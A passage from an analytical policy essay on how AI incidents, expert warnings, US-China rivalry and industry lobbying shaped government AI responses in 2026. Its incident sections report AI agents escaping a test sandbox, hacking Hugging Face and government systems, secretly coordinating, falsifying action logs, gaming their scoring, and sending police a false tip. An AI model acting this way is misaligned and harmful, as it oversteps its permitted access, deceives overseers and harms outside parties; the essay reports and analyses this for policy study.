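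He recommended much greater transparency. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face and could not examine other incidents. He also wanted the government to make companies shift computing power away from AI research and development, which would cost them more than most proposals from researchers. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for this work, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share.

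An invitation to testify shows that Hawley wanted senators to hear this argument, but not that Kokotajlo changed anyone's mind. Hawley had supported licensing AI models since 2023. Four days later Trump created a task force on what he now called "super intelligence", and its head, Jay Clayton, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reports. This is close to Kokotajlo's request for transparency, but Clayton's example was incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A bill that limited how much computing power companies may spend on automating their research would be better evidence of Kokotajlo's influence, since incident reports alone would not lead lawmakers to that remedy.

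## Do incidents persuade governments more than warnings do?

Senators heard Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony less than three months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they might not have invited him otherwise. But an incident does not guarantee a stronger response than a warning. In 2023 President Biden made companies report on their largest models when he had little more than warnings to go on, while in 2026, after several incidents, President Trump mostly asked companies for voluntary promises. The two presidents disagreed about regulation, which probably explains much of the difference.

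In Haas's theory, incidents matter because they lead officials to look for an explanation. That explanation may come from a company, a police force or a political ally instead of the expert who gave the warning. If Haas was right, officials should act after they hear an explanation, and their measures should fit it. If the incident matters more than the explanation, they should act soon after it happens, whatever experts tell them.

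### What happened, and who explained it

The first shock of 2026 came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model's cyber abilities. The results were still a warning, because nobody had yet used the model to steal from a bank, but officials could see a working system instead of imagining one.

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into accounts on four other services, though OpenAI found no wider damage there, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*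 reported that OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had not intended to release.

OpenAI published its own account and let three outsiders examine the evidence, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. The outsiders reported on 26 August that more than 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It seems the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Some had also falsified records of their actions on a small scale. METR took no payment for the work, but it looked mostly at one week in July and did not review how OpenAI had handled the incident.

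METR and Redwood belong to the community that had been warning about loss of control. They now had evidence that no senator or journalist could collect, and Haas expected experts in that position to influence governments. Their membership in that community also gave sceptics a reason to ask whether the investigators had found what they expected.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several American government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the models had read only public information. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*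 reported. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told Shapira that agents had hacked the Australian government.

### Inquiries in Congress and at the FTC

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack in July, but Senator Josh Hawley did not open his investigation until 9 September, two weeks after METR's assessment. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had announced his resignation, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Hawley sent Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a letter with 16 questions, and he cited METR's findings. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also used recent warnings about existential risk to bolster his case.

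Among other members of Congress, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of its models. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause other advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Lawmakers seemed to be responding to Coxon as well as to the attack, according to an Associated Press report that Business Standard published as *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

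This sequence fits the idea that officials need an explanation before they act, but it is not strong evidence, because Congress is usually away in August and Hawley had wanted to license AI models since 2023. He also wrote that OpenAI had known about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue, but METR's investigators had not determined when OpenAI found out.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

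On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An unnamed source quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said that the commission had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. If so, the attack cannot have started the inquiry, though it may have sped it up. In October the commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, also under consumer protection law.

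The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, compares AI to a tool and avoids describing it as an agent with a will of its own. He thinks companies should be liable for the harm their products do, so his approach treats a rogue agent much like any other faulty product. This is ordinary politics, but a subpoena is much harder for companies to refuse than a request for voluntary cooperation.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

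On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. They conceded that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

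ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported that Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. The companies can choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

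The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). AI safety researchers mostly use the new term in warnings, but Trump meant it as praise. Anyone who measured the researchers' influence by counting words in government documents would have greatly overestimated it that October.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Ferguson, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump told it to make sure America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence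 Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reported that it is also expected to look at how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

In November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the new task force's targets as foreign states, international criminals, and people or companies engaged in fraud, all of them human culprits. No foreign state or criminal gang had sent OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, so the incident that alarmed Congress would have fallen largely outside the task force's scope.

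The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, when they would also "aim" to have completed a first board review. The White House repeated its view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A government that wanted to securitise AI would probably not have repeated this reassurance.

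| Response | Can it compel companies? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's investigation | Not so far; he sent a letter requesting answers | Answers due on 1 October; hearing held on 30 September |
| FTC inquiry | Yes, through subpoenas | Subpoenas sent to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| State lawsuit against OpenAI | Yes, if the states win | Filed in October |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines at the end of December |
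| Super Intelligence Force | It has no new powers over companies | Report due around the start of February 2027 |
| Justice Department task force | Only under existing law | Set up on 5 November |

The responses that can compel companies rest on laws that existed long before the incidents.

### Had experts prepared the explanation?

Experts had written down many of the ideas that officials discussed that autumn. In March 2025 Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed requiring companies to report AI incidents to a government agency. Ortega worked for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count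 as an incident, including a near miss. The company would have 24 hours to notify the agency, which could investigate and then require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

Ortega borrowed these rules from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous microbes. He listed loss of control as a threat to national security alongside cyber-attacks and biological weapons, though he called it more speculative. Officials who wanted to discuss rogue agents without talking about human extinction could have drawn on his work. But members of Congress had proposed incident reporting before he wrote, so the similarity does not show that anyone got the idea from him.

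His plan would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, because he wanted companies to report incidents involving models they had released to the public, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. He noted that companies could in principle write a national security case for models they used internally, but he left that out of the proposal.

The wording of the accord is better evidence of the safety researchers' influence. In his June order on screening models, Trump was concerned with outsiders who might attack American computers. In September the companies promised him that they would monitor the "alignment" of their models and ensure that these "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The concern had moved from what people do with AI to what AI systems do on their own, and "alignment" is the researchers' word for that problem. However, the companies that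 signed the accord use the word every day and may have supplied it, and Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Jeremie Harris told Shapira that when he and his brother Edouard began briefing American officials in the early 2020s, many found the danger far-fetched but agreed that it would be worrying if AI kept improving. Others, he said, assumed that another agency was dealing with it. Officials who had already half accepted the argument might be quicker to believe it when agents really did escape. However, his account is our only source for these conversations, and he does not say whether any of the same officials worked on the responses in 2026.

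### Would the incidents have been enough?

Trump had dismissed the experts' warnings, but after the summer's incidents he signed a document about models that hack. This suggests that the incidents persuaded him more than the warnings had. Breaking into another company's computers is already a crime when a person does it, so a president can want to stop it without accepting any theory about AI.

Some of the dates count against this explanation. Trump signed the June order before the attack, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the government's voluntary reviews of new models would probably mirror evaluations already under way. The FTC also seems to have started early. Mythos could explain both the order and the FTC's early start, but in that case the shock that moved the government was something experts had deliberately looked for.

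The incidents also do not explain why officials responded so differently. Sanders saw a reason to halt development, Van Hollen a reason to inform cybersecurity agencies, Ferguson a question of product liability, and Trump a reason for companies to police themselves. Likewise, the nerve-agent accidents of the 1960s did not determine what Nixon decided. The AI incidents did not remove the usual obstacles in Congress either. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little about it.

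The incidents probably made some response unavoidable, and experts influenced how officials described the problem. But the main federal response was voluntary, which neither the incidents nor the experts' influence explains. The administration's dislike of regulation seems a better explanation.

### Were these just security failures?

In November 2026 an essay in Breakthrough Journal argued that the incidents were real but that people were drawing the wrong lesson from them. OpenAI had given its agents impossible tasks and a nearly unlimited computing budget, kept them in a poorly secured environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The agents had learned to cheat in training because undetected cheating earned a reward. The essayists see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say every prominent incident involved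 models in tests designed to find their limits, and compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something fails.

The two essayists admit they have no special expertise in AI. They have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, so they may be quick to see another false alarm. But their account of the causes is detailed and mostly plausible. It also helps explain why officials as different as Ferguson and the Justice Department's lawyers could respond without accepting the safety researchers' larger claims.

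This is a weaker objection to those researchers than it first seems, because they do not need to claim that an AI system has a will. Many of them have long feared that training would reward systems for appearing to succeed, and that the systems would then cheat in ways their developers had not intended. The essay describes this happening. And test pilots try to keep a prototype away from other people's property. If a prototype crashed into a neighbouring company's offices, the authorities would want to know more than whether the pilots had been testing its limits.

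The main disagreement is about what to do next. If the cause was bad security, OpenAI needs stronger barriers and a better way of scoring its agents. If more capable agents will keep finding ways around barriers, companies may also need to slow down. The essayists want governments to deal with serious dangers, especially the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states. They think talk of extinction distracts from disasters that might kill hundreds of millions of people. A government that took their advice would manage AI as a risk, which is also what many safety researchers have asked for.

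### Waiting for a deadly accident

The Harris brothers doubt that any incident so far has been bad enough to persuade governments. They expect an "AI Chernobyl", an accident that frightens Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping into negotiating a slowdown. Jeremie Harris imagines 93 million people losing power for a month and two million of them dying. Trump would then meet Xi and have to make sure China stopped too. Harris rules out an ordinary treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also says that, with today's technology, neither country could confidently check the other's compliance, so he wants the United States to prepare the means of enforcement now.

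This is a sensible reason to prepare, but the prediction is hard to test, because if a serious accident brings no agreement, the brothers can say that too few people died. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI without a disaster having occurred, though talks fall far short of a halt. A deadly accident could also worsen relations between the two countries, for instance if each suspected the other of causing it. Officials would again need someone to explain what had happened, and intelligence agencies might reach them before AI safety researchers did.

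### Evidence that could settle the matter

Drafts of the accord would show who asked for the word "alignment" and the promise about hacking. If White House staff took them from a researcher's briefing, that would be good evidence that experts shaped the response. If they first appeared in a company's draft, the researchers' influence was indirect at best. Government papers from before July would also help, because they could show whether officials were already planning for escaped agents in the spring. If so, the officials had heeded someone's warning. If they had never considered the possibility, they probably learned about it from the news.

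Governments outside the United States offer another test, because all of them could read about the Hugging Face incident but they differ in how closely they work with AI safety researchers. If only those with close ties now require companies to report incidents, the ties probably mattered, but if other governments require it too, the incident was probably enough to persuade them.

More testing could help show whether the incidents were ordinary security failures. OpenAI could let outsiders repeat the July tests with a fairer scoring system and a properly secured environment. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay would look right if the agents stopped cheating and stayed inside that environment, but complacent if they kept getting out or if released models with their safeguards on did similar things. The outsiders would need better access than METR had. Hawley complained that METR could not question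 the internal model, which he linked to 95 per cent of the agents' attack activity.

Clayton's report should provide some evidence sooner. We would learn little from a general call for companies to share information, since OpenAI has asked for incident reporting too. We would learn more if Clayton recommended a legal duty to report near misses within a day, because that would match the details of Ortega's proposal. If he extended the duty to unreleased models, he would be responding to an event in July that Ortega's rules did not cover.

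## How much of the security framing comes from rivalry between states?

The American government shared Jay Clayton's worry about not being first before ChatGPT was released, and did not get it from AI safety researchers. By 2019 Washington and Beijing both described AI as a matter of national security, but each feared having less of it than the other. Safety researchers fear the technology itself. The two fears often call for opposite measures, because a government afraid of falling behind will hurry. Rivalry therefore explains much of the security language around AI, but not why officials began to worry about systems that nobody controls.

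### Beijing and Washington before ChatGPT

In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. The plan set a goal for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Pan Yunhe and other members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering helped shape the plan by urging a national programme they called "AI 2.0", but they were promoting the technology rather than warning against it. The State Council also listed some risks, such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy, and asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

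Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, applied securitisation theory to this policy in 2021. He argued that the central government had securitised AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traced the security language to China's old anxieties about technological backwardness, the Communist Party's concern for its own rule, and tension with other great powers. He also thought this language could undermine China's aims for AI. It gives foreign governments another reason to withhold their chips from China.

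Whether this was securitisation in the strict sense is debatable. Local officials in a one-party state seldom refuse openly, so their acceptance is hard to observe. Subsidies for a favoured industry are also ordinary policy in China. Zeng's study is still good evidence that a government can talk about AI as a security matter for its own reasons.

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and the other fourteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In their final report, in March 2021, they warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it within a decade. They wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026, and the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China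 in chipmaking. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons because they doubted that Russia or China would comply with one, but they wanted both countries to promise that only people could order the use of nuclear weapons.

The commission had some contact with people who worry about catastrophic risk. One member, Jason Matheny, later urged Congress to make companies report large training runs. But Congress had asked the commission to study national security and competition, so it would surely have written about China without him.

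### The October 2022 chip controls

The export controls that the US Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022 are the best test of how much of the security framing came from rivalry between states and how much from AI safety researchers. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, or the machines for making advanced chips, and they could rarely expect to get one. The rules also covered many chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Americans needed permission even to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips.

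The department said China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. None of its reasons concerned AI escaping human control. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

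Analysts from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had done much of the preparatory work. Matheny founded CSET in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funded much AI safety research. In 2020 two CSET analysts, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued that China could not run advanced chip factories without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those countries refused to sell the machines, China would have to keep relying on democracies for its best chips. Khan then joined the staff of Biden's National Security Council, where another former CSET fellow, Tarun Chhabra, was in charge of technology. So people who had worked on such a policy outside government now held posts where they could promote it.

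But the United States had been restricting computer exports for decades. During the Cold War, it and its allies kept advanced machines from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer because it believed Chinese scientists were using such machines for nuclear weapons work. In 2018, before CSET existed, American officials began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, from selling one to China.

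Keeping China's armed forces behind was therefore the government's own aim, and officials had already found part of the means. The analysts added a detailed account of which machines China could not replace. They also made it easier to defend controls on a whole country, whereas earlier controls had mostly targeted named companies and laboratories. But officials departed from Khan and Flynn's plan, which depended on China continuing to need foreign chips. The 2022 rules cut off China's access to the best chips as well as the machines.

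CSET could employ so many analysts because of Open Philanthropy's money, but that funding is poor evidence that the foundation's fears influenced the government. Even if a donor hoped that scarcer chips would make AI safer, officials could see the military use of the controls without sharing that hope. In terms of the four levels of influence, the experts helped obtain a measure within a frame that others had set.

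They had little control over what happened next. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far above the 2022 limits, in return for a share of the revenue. Then, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies based in the United States are exempt. CSET analysts had written about the overseas data centre loophole in 2023. The administration began closing it after a spying scandal involving Nvidia, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Beijing has called the spying allegations a smear.

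### Did rivalry sideline the scientists?

Kalish asks why AI safety researchers won no lasting influence in either country. According to Kalish, the Chinese state sponsored principles of AI ethics and brought some of the researchers into official institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. A 2024 Chinese technical standard, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, fits that description well. Companies must "treat with caution" any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, a concern that comes from AI safety research rather than from censorship. But the standard's more specific requirements concern speech. A company must suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day.

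The Chinese scientists who worry about losing control of AI are establishment figures. Andrew Yao, who signed a statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has won the Turing Award, and Xi Jinping sent him a letter of praise in 2024. Another signatory, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, has compared AI with nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. Fang Binxing, whom many call the father of China's internet censorship system, warned in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and fight human beings. In July 2024, four months after the Dialogues met in Beijing, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.

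This sequence suggests that the scientists had some influence, but the Party's wording is hard to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so *anquan* oversight could be aimed at runaway models, foreign hackers or forbidden opinions. "Controllable" is just as unclear, and the State Council had already used it in 2017, six years before the first of the Dialogues. Wasil and Durgin show that eminent Chinese scientists hold these views, but do not say who listened to them. Drafts of the Central Committee's decision would resolve more of this uncertainty, but outsiders are unlikely to see them.

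A further weakness of Kalish's explanation is that the thesis compares two great powers in competition with each other, so it cannot show what would have happened without the competition. Britain, which is not competing for supremacy in AI, is a useful third case. Its researchers kept their institute through a change of government but never got a law that binds AI companies. This suggests that rivalry weakened the researchers' position in Washington and Beijing, but that they might have fallen short without it.

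Events since the thesis appeared also count against its strongest claim, that a conflict with the state's ideas of power and competition can sideline even a robust expert community. By late 2026 Trump and Xi were both talking about keeping AI under human control while still competing with each other. But the accidents of that summer did more to make the subject urgent than any success the researchers had.

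### The argument for staying ahead

Trump treats the rivalry as a reason not to slow down. "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins," he said on 20 November, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued more carefully the same day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that once technological primacy is a national security imperative, the administration can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

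The argument is reasonable if the main danger is what a hostile government might do with AI, since an American pause would then give China an advantage. It is much weaker if the main danger is losing control of AI, because a lead of some months does not make an American model easier to control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Supporters can reply that the leading country has more time for precautions and can negotiate from a stronger position. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, sees some of this in Trump. He says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks with China.

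The administration evidently cares about trade, diplomacy and Nvidia's revenue as well as primacy. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split in the cabinet, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling chips to China and Bessent more hawkish. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

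The United States and China are also gathering partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares Pax Silica with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica is an American-led group of 26 signatories that wants AI supply chains to depend less on China. China launched the other organization in July 2026, and it now has 37 members. The two groups only partly resemble Cold War blocs. Pax Silica is not binding, Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia signed a declaration with Washington and agreed days later to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety.

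### The US–China AI dialogue

The agreement of September 2026 grew out of trade diplomacy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials meeting in New York before Xi's state visit discussed how to share information about AI risks and warn each other of threats. Diplomats from the Biden administration had already met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but that meeting produced no agreement. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, nevertheless called the New York talks the two countries' first AI dialogue.

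The two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side, which match almost word for word except in their term for the technology.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
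| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Second measure | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "AI". Beijing also gave the subject little prominence. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh.

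InfoCom noted that neither the United States nor China had explained what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear in mid-November who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to go further in the next round and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next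 day Trump told journalists that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. It is less clear whether specialists compared their testing methods, because accounts of the summit mostly describe what the leaders said.

Bessent also said that the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not yet decided what counts as a major operation. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but the only evidence for it so far is Bessent's television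 interview.

Experts had suggested something similar at the International Dialogues' Venice meeting in 2024. But Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so officials who remembered it could have thought of another without help from computer scientists. Finance and trade officials prepared this one. Specialists at Brookings gave public advice in October, after the leaders had agreed (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

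Bessent's stated purpose for the channel is better evidence of expert influence. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported that he named two dangers before the summit, cyber-attacks by non-state groups and the behaviour of uncontrolled agents. Safety researchers had worked on the second for years. But by then he could have picked up the concern from the news about Hugging Face, or from Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

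Rivalry also gives both countries a reason to want a hotline. If American agents got into a Chinese power station by accident, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and Washington would want a quick way to explain. Neither government would have to accept that AI threatens humanity to see the use of a hotline. The nuclear strategists made progress in much the same way. Sears's theory suggests that agreement will go no further while each power mainly fears the other, and Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

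In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for the US-China channel to work, each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on when to notify each other. No federal law yet requires American developers to make such reports, so the Chinese government could learn of an escaped AI agent before the US government does.

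## How much influence does the AI industry have by comparison?

Rivalry with China gave American officials a reason not to slow down the country's AI companies, which have often encouraged that reasoning. The companies have far more lobbyists than AI safety researchers do, and have often managed to remove the clauses they disliked most from proposed laws. But researchers helped shape California's and the European Union's laws on advanced models. The companies also disagree with one another about regulation, and some of their leaders now give much the same warnings as the researchers.

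### Money and lobbyists

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 federal lobbyists between April and June 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Eleven large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Much of that money came from older companies with other concerns, such as child safety laws. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $5.8 million, a record quarter for each.

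AI safety organisations have much less to spend on politics than the AI industry. In 2024 philanthropists gave the whole field at most about $130 million, much of it for research and training. In 2025 Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The two figures cover different years, and not all the lobbyists' clients were AI companies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a finding that industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, leaving 15 per cent for safety groups and everyone else.

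Campaign money is more evenly divided. In the 2026 elections, the political network Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that wants more AI safeguards, complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation (Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026)), but that was not true of the elections. But some of the money for stricter rules also came from the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

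These sums reflect how much each side cared but not what it got in return. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying disclosure does not even reveal whether a company supported or opposed a particular clause.

### How companies reach officials

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. They define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A company that persuades a minister to adopt a good policy therefore doesn't meet their definition.

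| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards certain harms, or towards ready-made rules | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund research and promote academics who agree with them | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models, or release only the favourable ones | 9 |
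| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which then influences officials | 7 |

A former congressional staffer described one form of agenda-setting, in which companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have the best information there. Anthropic's published safety policy and the voluntary promises of 2023 may also have set the agenda, by offering legislators a model of regulation that the companies had already accepted. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

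Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, whereas the classic theory of capture concerns established companies that seek strict rules to keep competitors out. The counts should be treated with some caution because the interviewers showed people a list of channels and asked which mattered. The counts also reflect what experts thought important in early 2024, before most of the contests over legislation.

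Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, they identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are better evidence of what companies tried than of whether it worked.

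AI safety donors use some of the same channels as AI companies, such as academic research and congressional fellowships. The companies' main advantage is probably that they know what their unreleased models can do, while outsiders have to ask them.

### National security as an argument against rules

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found national-security language in the replies from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, partly so that the country could focus on national security. Abiri calls the idea behind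 such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules because speed will protect it better.

This is an unusual kind of securitising move, because the companies wanted fewer rules for themselves rather than new powers for the state.

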